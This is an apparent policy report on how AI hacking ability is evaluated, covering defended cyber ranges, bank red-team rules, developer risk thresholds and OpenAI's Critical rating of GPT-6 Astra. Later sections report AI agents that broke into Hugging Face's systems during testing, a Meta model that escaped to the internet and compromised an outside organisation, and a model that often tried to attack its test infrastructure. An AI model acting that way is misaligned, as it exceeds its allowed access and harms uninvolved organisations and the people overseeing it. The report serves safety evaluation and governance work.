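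### Whose skill does the score measure?

Adding a defender makes a test more realistic, but the result then depends on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's. On the company network in *Synthetic APTs*, the same attacking model took over more than twice as many machines when alias2-mini was defending as when Opus 4.6 was. A developer could make its model look less dangerous by testing it against a stronger defender or giving the defender a longer head start.

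The software around an AI defender also matters. A live network can produce hundreds of events a second, while the important decisions concern one intruder's steps over several minutes. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defender whose software groups events by the user or machine responsible before the model reads them, which reduces them to an amount that current models can handle. A model that defends well with this software might therefore defend poorly without it.

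Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that fixed ranges become too easy as models improve, but a range with an AI defender could stay difficult because the defender would improve too. That would help evaluators who want to rank several attackers against the same defender. It is less helpful for a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do to today's companies. If defenders improved as much as attackers, scores might never rise, even as new models became able to break into companies that still had last year's defences.

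Evaluators could keep one defender unchanged for several years so that attackers' scores are comparable over time. They could add a second defender, the best available, to see how much a well-protected company could limit the damage. They would also need to run each attacker on the same network, for the same length of time, with no defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one AI defender protected a database server on the larger MHBench network. The paper credits it with keeping 33% of the flags safe, but the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags, as many as with no defender.

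## How do professional red-team exercises score an attacker?

Organisations were hiring people to attack their networks long before AI models could do it. In the most demanding of these exercises, the attackers target a working organisation whose staff are free to stop them. None of the AI studies described so far combined a working organisation with staff who could stop the attack. The people who run these exercises have had years to work out what the attackers should know at the start and what to do when an attack stalls.

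### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A *vulnerability scan* is the cheapest way to check a network. A program compares the machines with a list of known flaws and unsafe settings and reports any matches. It normally doesn't exploit what it finds, so the organisation doesn't learn whether an attacker could have used a flaw to gain access.

In a *penetration test*, testers try to exploit weaknesses in an agreed set of systems and report as many as they can. The security staff usually know about the test, so the testers have little reason to hide. In a *red-team exercise*, the attackers try to reach a particular objective, such as the payment system, by any route the rules allow. Most staff don't know about the exercise, because part of its purpose is to find out whether they notice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*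 that its red-team assessments are meant to test an organisation's ability to detect and respond to attacks.

EU rules for testing financial companies make a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a conventional penetration test often examines "a single system or environment in isolation" and does not assess a targeted attack on a whole company, including its people and procedures. Component tests of AI models have the same limitation. A range without defenders is closer to a penetration test of a whole network, since the model must move through many machines but does not need to avoid detection.

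### Testing a bank under EU rules

Financial regulators have published detailed rules for red-team exercises. The Bank of England introduced the UK's scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The euro area's central banks have a similar framework called TIBER-EU. In both, testers study the attackers a company is likely to face and then imitate them on its live systems.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for many large financial companies. Major banks must have one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) updated TIBER-EU to match. *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (ECB, 2025) describes the framework as guidance on carrying out the tests safely and consistently across the EU. Only DORA and its technical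 standards are legally binding (ECB guide for banks, 2025).

A test begins when the responsible authority notifies the bank. The bank sets up a *control team*, a small group of staff who manage the test and keep it secret from their colleagues. Within six months the bank must propose which of its critical functions to test, and its board and the authority must both approve the choice. The testers' objectives, called *flags*, are important goals within the systems that support a critical function. For a payments system, a flag might be the ability to approve a transfer, whereas in an AI benchmark it is often a secret string.

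Next, an outside company typically spends about four weeks gathering threat intelligence. It works out who might attack the bank, how they usually operate, and what they could learn about the bank. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. At most one of these may be based on a hypothetical future threat rather than on intelligence about real threats.

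The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report to the control team and the authority every week, but the bank's defenders, the *blue team*, do not know a test is under way. The regulation requires this secrecy because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. If someone notices the testers anyway, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. As a last resort, the testers and defenders may work together openly. One method is "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers and then let them carry on.

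The bank tells its defenders about the test only after the attack has ended. The testers have four weeks to write their report and the defenders have ten weeks to write theirs. Within the same ten weeks, the two sides replay the attack together, compare what each did, and explore questions that the attack left open. The bank must then send the authority a summary and a repair plan that gives the root cause of each problem.

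None of these steps requires scoring the attackers. The authority attests only that the bank carried out the test properly. A bank can lose control of its payment system during the exercise and still meet its legal obligation, provided it ran the test by the rules and plans its repairs.

### Starting inside, and getting help

In an *assumed breach* exercise, the organisation gives the attackers access to its network at the start, usually through an ordinary employee's account or computer. This saves time if the organisation mainly wants to know what an intruder could do once inside. AISI likewise started models inside its ranges. But the exercise leaves out the break-in, which may be when defenders are most likely to notice the attackers.

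A *leg-up* is help that the control team gives to testers who have no other reasonable way to continue. The EU regulation distinguishes information leg-ups, such as a description of an internal system, from access leg-ups, such as a working account. The testers must plan when they might need one, and any additions to the plan need approval from the control team and the authority's test managers.

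Suppose a bank has four layers of protection, and testers spend the first five weeks of a 12-week test failing to get past the first layer. The control team then gives them a leg-up, in this case an employee's account, and they get past the other three. Without the leg-up, they might have spent all 12 weeks outside, and the bank would not have found out that its inner layers were weak. But if the report left out the leg-up, readers would think that all four layers had failed. A report that includes it shows that the testers could not break in from outside in five weeks but could reach the objective from an employee's account.

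AI evaluators could use leg-ups to learn more from failed runs. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of AISI's Cooling Tower range, for example, AISI could have given it access to the industrial part and let it continue. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the objective on Zero Energy. A series of leg-ups, each placing the model one layer further in, would have shown where it failed and whether it could have handled the rest.

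Leg-ups also help evaluators estimate the chance of rare successes. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 20% of runs and, once inside, reaches the objective half the time. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. In ten unaided runs, there is a 35% chance of seeing no complete attack, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model can't complete one. If the evaluator gives the model access whenever it fails to break in, all ten runs provide evidence about the later stages.

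This calculation works only if the access the evaluator provides is similar to what the model would have gained by itself. A model that broke in unaided might have learned passwords and the network's layout along the way, or set off alarms that made the rest of the attack harder. Evaluators should therefore report results after a leg-up separately from unaided results, and describe exactly what the model received.

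Attackers can also get help by accident. In one test, a router fault let the models reach Zero Energy's internal systems directly. Every run had this advantage, so the test could not show how the models would have done without it.

### One red team, two organisations

In August 2026, CISA published advisory AA26-237A, about two exercises its red team ran at the same time. Both organisations had volunteered. Organisation A provides government services, and Organisation B is a water and wastewater utility. The team used similar methods against both. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the advisory identifies no zero-day. The team apparently relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as unsafe settings and badly stored passwords.

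News reports differ on how well the utility did. The headline of Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, suggests that the utility kept the attackers from getting far. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's statement that "in both environments, the red team achieved full domain compromise". This gave the team control of the system that manages each organisation's Windows accounts and machines. At the utility, however, the team achieved this only after the defenders had stopped its first attack and trusted contacts inside had given it access to another machine.

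| Stage | Organisation A (government services) | Organisation B (water utility) |
|---|---|---|
| First access through phishing emails | Four workstations, with no effective response | Three workstations, which defenders isolated after about 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Help from inside | None reported | Access to one machine, equal to what the team had lost |
| Control of the Windows domain | Yes | Yes, after the help |
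| Sensitive business systems and cloud services | Yes | Yes, after the help |
| Industrial control network | No attempt reported | Reached a gateway machine, which defenders isolated |

Organisation A's security software raised alerts, but nobody acted on them effectively. Thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity ratings, hid the real ones. The organisation also had several security operations centres, and IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that they used different products and could not see each other's alerts. In one case, staff looked into suspicious activity on a server but could not find out its owner or purpose, so they recorded the alert as a false alarm. The red team could read the security staff's email to check whether anybody had noticed.

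An alert of only medium severity led the utility's defenders to the red team. They investigated and disconnected the affected machines. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by an information-sharing body for water companies, attributes their success to knowing what normal activity looked like and having the authority to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget.

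The two exercises differed in that the phishing emails at Organisation A came from a genuine internal address, because the team had already found a web application with default passwords. That may have made the emails more convincing, but it would not explain why staff failed to act on the later alerts. The utility's quick response is also limited evidence that it could keep out a real attacker, who could continue sending emails until one went unnoticed.

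The phishing test showed how quickly the defenders could stop a break-in, which CISA would not have seen if the team had started inside. The assumed breach then showed that someone with access to one machine could take over the utility's domain and read its employees' email. The utility would not have learned this if CISA had stopped when the utility isolated the three workstations. During the assumed breach, the defenders caught the team again at the gateway to the industrial network. According to Paganini, the gateway also had no outbound internet connection, which kept the team's software from working. At least two layers therefore helped stop the attack there.

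If the attacker had been an AI model, an evaluator who tested it only on Organisation A would have recorded an end-to-end compromise from outside. An evaluator who tested it only on the utility would have recorded a failure from outside and a success from inside, even though the model was equally capable in all three cases.

### What AI evaluators can borrow

A red-team exercise is meant to assess the organisation under attack. The EU rules set a minimum level of experience for the testers, requiring a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and two more testers with at least two years each. If the testers are good, the report mostly reflects the bank's weaknesses. An AI evaluation is meant to assess the attacker, so evaluators need every model to attack the same target under the same conditions, so that differences in results come from the models.

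A live organisation is poorly suited to comparing attackers' skill. It repairs the weaknesses that one attacker reveals, so the next faces a harder target. Success can also depend on luck. In the exercise described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA's phishing emails failed, but the team got in through a remote-control program that someone had left on a web server after an earlier search for vulnerabilities. The organisation needed to know about that program, but finding it was weak evidence of the team's skill at breaking into networks.

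An organisation can also learn a lot from an attack that does not reach its objective. CISA (2023) describes a team that took control of a large US organisation's account system undetected. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, kept the team out of one target, and the team ran out of time before reaching another. An end-to-end score would count that attack as a failure, but the organisation learned that its monitoring had missed an intruder with extensive access. If the attacker had been an AI, its evaluators would have learned that it could get most of the way without being caught.

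Planned leg-ups are probably the easiest of these practices to adopt. Before testing, evaluators could decide to give a particular password to any model that has used a quarter of its budget without getting past a layer. They would apply the same rule to every model, because otherwise one might do better only because it had more help. They would also need to record how much budget each model had left when it received the password.

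The joint replay would help with tests that include defenders. Prinos and Brush found it hard to match a commercial product's alerts to the attacks that caused them. If the attacker's and defender's records were in one timeline, evaluators could check which action triggered each alert and whether the response made any difference. CISA says its SILENTSHIELD exercises follow a similar sequence. The red team first attacks without notice and measures *dwell time*, how long an intruder can remain on the network, and then works openly with the defenders. One such exercise in 2023 took about eight months.

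Secrecy matters for AI defenders as well as for human ones. In the studies of AI attackers and AI defenders, the defender's only job was to protect the network against an attack. It didn't have to pick the attack out from thousands of false alarms, as Organisation A's staff had to. Simulated networks with no real users also produce less of the ordinary activity that causes false alarms, so they probably make detection too easy. Evaluators could add simulated employees who log in, move files and make mistakes. They could also include periods with no attack to see how often the defender raises a false alarm.

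Threat intelligence could help evaluators choose test conditions. A realistic starting position for a criminal who buys stolen passwords is an employee's account and a modest budget. A state agency may have unpublished exploits, expert staff and months to work. If evaluators stated which attacker they were simulating, readers could more easily tell whether an advantage such as internal access made the test unrealistic or was part of the scenario.

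Other features of red-team exercises are less useful for measuring AI. A bank goes through each scenario once, which may be enough to find serious weaknesses but not to estimate a success rate. AI evaluators can reset a simulated network and repeat the attack, as AISI did on Zero Energy. The EU rules also forbid human testers, who work on live systems, to deliberately interrupt critical functions or destroy equipment without authorisation. An exercise may therefore show that testers got into a position to cause damage, but not whether they would have succeeded. On a simulated network, a model can complete the attack.

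The results of red-team tests on banks are mostly confidential because they describe weaknesses in systems still in use. CISA does not name the organisations it tests even when it publishes the findings. Confidentiality makes sense when the aim is to help one organisation improve its security, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test with a different attacker. If a developer relied on such a test to decide how dangerous its model was, others would have to trust its judgement about both the model and the target.

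Professional red teams could contribute more directly by attacking the simulated networks that evaluators use to test AI. A few teams with the same starting position, objective and leg-up rules as the models would provide the human completion times that AISI lacks for Zero Energy. The teams should get more time than the models if they need it. Bank tests last at least 12 weeks, and a team that ran out of time after two days would provide little evidence of how hard the network was.

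## What do developers' risk thresholds count, and how would each rule rate the same model?

A bank can complete a red-team exercise without deciding whether the attackers won, but an AI developer has to decide whether a model has reached a certain level of ability, because its safety framework requires stronger safeguards from that level on. The frameworks describe each level in a sentence or two, so developers have a lot of freedom in choosing what evidence to accept.

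### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, while a Critical model could create a kind of threat with no close precedent. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

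A model can reach either level by finding and exploiting flaws or by carrying out end-to-end attacks.

| Level | By finding and exploiting flaws | By end-to-end attack | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Have safeguards ready before release |
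| Critical | With no human help, find flaws and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" | From only a general goal, "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Have safeguards ready during development too, even if it never releases the model |

At the High level, the two routes are examples of how a model might remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, so OpenAI could accept other evidence. At the Critical level they are the only routes, and either is enough. A model that can exploit flaws in enough products could reach Critical even if it never attacked a company's network. A model could also reach Critical without finding a flaw in any product, for example by inventing a new way to combine stolen passwords with badly configured machines. Neither level's definition mentions an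 active defender.

OpenAI has relied on component tests to assess High capability. It says it used its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench until models saturated both. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

The wording of the Critical level seems to rule out some component results. Irregular's browser exploit worked with the content sandbox off, so it was not a functional exploit against the browser customers use. It could still count as "operationally relevant" for the High level, because an attacker who already had a sandbox escape could use it.

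### "Many", "hardened" and "critical systems"

OpenAI's threshold table does not define how many systems a model must exploit to meet its standard of "many." When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, the company's specialists had reported success against two systems, a browser and an operating system. Irregular had reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real products, or 38%. Two successes might be enough if the targets were among the best-protected software in wide use, because a model that can break those can probably break many weaker products. They would not be enough if "many" means a large share of the well-protected systems that an attacker might meet.

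The word "hardened" is no more precise. The High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and the Critical level to "hardened" ones, so Critical presumably means stronger protection. But the table doesn't list the protections a target must have. OpenAI described both of its specialists' targets as hardened, whereas Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened" ones. If OpenAI had used Irregular's phrase in its threshold, Irregular's results would have counted against a Critical rating.

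"Critical systems" could mean the computers that run power stations and banks, or any software that many people depend on. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios for Astra include both: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial equipment, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. A browser fits the first scenario, but success against one does not show that a model can attack industrial equipment, which often runs unusual software. Neither of the specialists' two tests covered such equipment.

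The requirement for no human intervention matters more in practice than any of these words. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, produced XBOW's Chrome chain. That chain would have been evidence for rating Sol as Critical if human help were allowed, but it did not count because XBOW's staff had divided the attack into smaller goals. OpenAI's specialists also intervened once in the browser test of Astra, when they noticed missing protections and told the model to attack the official release. They changed the target without suggesting how to attack it, so most readers would probably still call the research unaided.

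OpenAI's summary of the Critical level is looser than the threshold. OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that Astra could exploit flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The summary omits "critical" and "of all severity levels", so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI interpreted either phrase.

Under the framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a level. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as expert testing. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, not the automated scores alone, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it.

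This allows OpenAI to discount a misleading score, such as Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI suspects is inflated. It also makes the decision hard to check. Astra's system card gives indicative thresholds for several biology tests, including 36.4% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, but the text of its cyber section gives none for ExploitBench, ExploitGym or the newer V8 bugs.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, Google and Meta

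*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, compares the thresholds of the Forum's member developers. Setting thresholds is hard, according to the paper, partly because security keeps changing, so an ability that is advanced today may later be routine for defenders.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four types of threshold. A *capability threshold* describes something the model can do. An *outcome threshold* describes a harmful event and how much the model would contribute to it. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood or severity of harm, and a *compute threshold* limits the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk is closest to what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. For cybersecurity, most developers use capability thresholds, while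 Meta uses outcome thresholds.

Two concerns recur in the developers' thresholds: that a model might let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it might carry out a whole attack by itself. Most public tests of Astra cover only the model acting alone, so they don't show how much it would help a beginner.

The Forum also notes that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may need less help but could do more harm. A threshold written with beginners in mind may therefore give too little weight to a component exploit that would complete a spy agency's exploit chain.

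Several frameworks refer to well-protected targets, but the Forum found "limited consensus" on what counts as security best practice. The table compares the thresholds of Anthropic, Google and Meta. The wording for Anthropic and Google comes from the Forum's February 2026 report, and Meta's comes from version 2 of its framework.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Required state of the target | How Astra's public results fit |
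|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through zero-day exploit chains or "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" | None stated | The browser chain fits one example, but nobody has shown a hard-to-detect intrusion |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None stated | It depends on an estimate of harm that no single test provides |
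| Meta, Cyber 1 | Contribute substantially to a break-in that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, at much lower cost or in much less time than without advanced AI | Security "typical for that class of environment" | Zero Energy is evidence of the break-in but not of the loss |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit zero-days that would take expert teams a month or more to find, with the same scale of harm | "Current popular software" | The browser chain may fit, but OpenAI has not said how long experts would have needed |

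Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month as the Forum's report, so the row for Anthropic may reflect the older policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the revision weakened an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew Anthropic's control. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards.

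Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and plans its response. Version 3.1 adds lower, "tracked" levels for some other risks but none for cybersecurity.

Google's cyber level also carries different duties from OpenAI's Critical level. Google requires measures against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company, although it also looks at how well it protects the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing a Critical model. The two companies could therefore agree about a model's ability and still have to apply different safeguards when using it internally. When deciding whether the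 remaining risk is acceptable, Google may also consider what other companies' public models can do, so it could judge the same model less risky after a competitor released a similar one.

Meta's framework has changed the most. An earlier version listed the automated compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", with full patching and multifactor authentication as examples. This was the closest any of these companies came to a threshold for breaking into a defended company. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), drops that standard and requires only that the target have security typical for its kind of organisation.

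Meta's new threshold is easier to meet in one respect, because an attack can now count even if the network is months behind on patches, as many companies' networks are. But the new wording also requires the break-in to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A test on a simulated network would have been fairly direct evidence for the old threshold, but it cannot directly show this harm, so Meta also has to estimate what a similar attack would do in the real world.

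Meta still mentions hardened networks in an example of an ability that could lead to harm, but it treats this as a warning sign rather than as the threshold. The example is a model that can carry out complete intrusions in hardened, company-sized networks "without triggering detections". No other wording in the group covers whether a model can stay undetected throughout an attack on a well-protected company.

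The EU has not set a common test. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists cyber offence among the risks developers must manage but lets them define their own risk tiers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices line up with the code and with a California law on advanced AI. The document has its own tiers for cyber offence, but the company says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks.

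### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first warned the public about Astra on 7 August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company concluded the night before, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI did not publish the scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

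Axios reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government it would delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to Astra, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident. While running ExploitGym, agents based on another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's. In this type of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

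OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and Astra's early results. OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold on 18 August and resumed it on 28 August under new security rules.

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If the monitoring system raised its most serious alert, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

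A stronger measure in the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" once a model is Critical, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But in August 2026, when Astra might already have reached it, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

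In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it continued some training and evaluation under stricter controls. On 1 September, it rated Astra as Critical and said in the same announcement that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. A developer that reads its framework this way can do much of the work on safeguards before it makes the finding that would require a halt. This order is sensible if the developer pauses risky work in the meantime, as OpenAI partly did, but outsiders have to trust the developer's judgement about what may continue.

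To support the rating, OpenAI cited Astra's results on ExploitBench and the newer V8 bugs, and its specialists' attacks on a browser and an operating system. The announcement does not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met, but its summary describes finding and exploiting flaws. The evidence on network attacks was weaker at that time. Astra had solved nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, but OpenAI reported no takeover of a hardened company network.

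OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits on its cyber abilities. A small group of testers had early access for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to offer security professionals more access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

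The Critical rating therefore led to limits on defenders too. Without extra access, they can get little help from Astra in checking whether a flaw they have found is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate security work. The company also warned that its monitoring might wrongly pause or stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

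### One model under four counting rules

Suppose a developer had a single cyber threshold and had to choose which test results count towards it. The table applies four possible counting rules to the public evidence on GPT-6 Astra as of early December 2026. Each rule requires the model to succeed without human guidance.

| Counting rule | Relevant result | Date published | Does Astra meet the rule? |
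|---|---|---|---|
| Any success against a component | 100% on ExploitBench | 1 September | Yes |
| A complete exploit chain against a shipping product | Browser chain that worked on the official stable release | 3 September | Yes |
| Compromise of a hardened network without defenders | Zero Energy, in 11 of 11 completed runs | 1 December | Yes, unless "hardened" requires full patching and all normal protections |
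| Compromise of a defended live network | No published result found | – | Not shown |

If success against any one component counted, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified before Astra. GPT-5.5 had exploited one ExploitBench bug by May, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited some of the newer V8 bugs. OpenAI would have had to apply its strongest safeguards to GPT-5.5 at least three months before it first warned about Astra.

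The rule that requires a complete chain gives nearly the same date as OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox. But it was not clear that the attack worked on the official release until the system card came out on 3 September, so someone applying the rule strictly could not have been sure whether Astra met it before then. The operating-system exploit would not have been enough, because it was only local.

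Astra's rating under the network rule depends on how strictly one defines "hardened". Zero Energy qualifies under a lenient definition because AISI built strong controls into it. But the range also has missing patches, disabled Windows protections and a router fault, so under a strict definition Astra would still have to repeat its success on a network without those weaknesses.

No published test appears to show Astra taking over a live organisation whose staff were trying to stop it. Other models have broken into live systems by accident, including the one in the Hugging Face incident. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) described a similar case in a letter to Meta's chief executive. During a capture-the-flag test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access it should not have had and compromised an outside organisation. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August.

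Whether such an accident would satisfy the live-network rule depends on how the victim responded. If nobody noticed until afterwards, the model broke into a live network but did not have to overcome an active defender. The developer would also need records of what the model did and what the victim did in response, and most victims have good reasons not to publish their records.

The lack of a known accident involving Astra is weak evidence about its ability. In an OpenAI test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, models faced very hard ExploitGym tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never tried. Astra may therefore be better than Sol at breaking into live networks but less likely to do it by accident.

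### Publication dates and abilities

The four rules give dates for the same model that range from before its release to some time after December 2026. A developer that waited for public proof of a complete chain would have acted around the time it released Astra. One that waited for the Zero Energy results would have acted 89 days after the release, although the model OpenAI released in September could presumably already break into that network.

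The length of the attack probably explains little of that delay. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted under two days, and with enough computers AISI could have done all the runs at once. The range took five months to build, and AISI also had to get access to the model, check the results and write them up. If the range had been ready in August, the same evidence might have been available before Astra's release. AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day, so the publication date does not show which model acquired the ability first, or when.

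The date of a private test is better evidence, but it still shows only that the ability existed by then. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on 6 August, based on tests from the previous few days. Earlier versions of Astra may have had the same skills weeks before, but OpenAI had not yet run those tests on them. To estimate when an ability first appeared, a developer would need to save versions of a model throughout training and run the same test on each. That date matters more at OpenAI's Critical level than at its High level, because Critical safeguards must be in place during development.

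An ability can also appear after training ends, when someone gives the model better tools or instructions, so OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when XBOW used it to build the Chrome chain in early August, and the attack required no change to the model. A skilled team with similar software might have been able to build such a chain on the day OpenAI released Sol, even though the model's test results supported only a High rating.

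## Which rule misses danger, and which raises false alarms?

A rule that counts success on component tests is more likely to raise false alarms, which lead a developer to restrict a model that could not have done much harm. A rule that counts only complete attacks is more likely to miss danger and leave a dangerous model under ordinary safeguards. To judge how serious each problem is, a developer has to know how well results on one test predict performance on another.

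### What passing and failing show

Companies in some high-risk industries write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system's risk is acceptable. The UK nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of whom worked at AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), adapted the method to AI hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their template includes an *inability argument*, in which a company argues that a model's risk is acceptable because the model could not cause serious harm even with its safeguards off.

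The developer first lists ways the model could help someone do harm, each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In one example, a person with some technical training but no security experience uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for this ability and works out how well a junior security professional would do on them. If the person stays below that level even with the model's help, the developer can argue that the model does not make them as capable an attacker as a junior security professional.

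The template starts with the easiest harmful scenarios because a model that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning works best when the harder attack contains the easier one as a step. For example, if a Chrome exploit chain begins with running code inside V8, a model can't complete the chain more often than it completes that first step under the same conditions.

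Goemans and colleagues draw no conclusion from success on one component, and their logic would not support one, because a model that gets through the first step may fail at the second. Restoring the usual protections stopped about four in five of the exploits in ExploitGym, and GPT-6 Astra failed many of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios though it solved every network task.

Even the inference from failure depends on several assumptions, which Goemans and colleagues set out along with *defeaters*, or reasons the argument might not hold. The tasks have to resemble the real attack, but a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly. Scoring skills separately may also miss what the model can do by combining them. The testers have to get the model's best work with good tools, good instructions and sometimes extra training, and the model must not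 be hiding its ability. A government with a private collection of software flaws might train the model further than the testers could.

The list of scenarios must also be complete enough, but governments keep some attack methods secret, and nobody can test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet. The template therefore requires the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm may come too fast for this to work, and that a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

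For cyberattacks, the weakest assumption is often that the attacker must go through the component under test, since an exposed password may offer an easier way in. A test of the model alone can also mislead if attackers will have expert help, like the help XBOW's staff gave GPT-5.6 Sol. A few failures are also weak evidence that a model can't succeed. If it fails all ten of its independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

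Component tests are therefore better at showing that weak models lack dangerous hacking ability than at showing that strong models have it. But the leading models of late 2026 pass most of these tests, so their developers can't use them to argue that the models lack that ability. They would need to show that the models fail a harder test, and the harder the test, the less a failure rules out. If a developer counts only the compromise of hardened networks and its model fails, the developer still can't argue that the model is harmless to weakly defended companies, which are the easiest targets and, by the template's reasoning, the ones to test first.

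### The case for counting components

Models can usually carry out the parts of an attack before they can combine them. A rule that counts success against one component therefore gives the developer more time for strong safeguards, which are slow to build. This rule would have applied to GPT-5.5, months before OpenAI issued its first warning about Astra.

Developers cannot tell from a component score how long the remaining skills will take to appear. When a harder test is ready, running it is a good response to an early warning, and the developer need not treat the model as if it had already passed. When no harder test is ready, the developer has to decide on the component evidence or wait. In Astra's case, the Zero Energy results came almost three months after the release.

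A second argument is that a skilled person can supply whatever the model lacks. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" make it more likely that someone will find and exploit flaws at scale, as The Record reported. Malicious users do ask AI for individual parts of an attack. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

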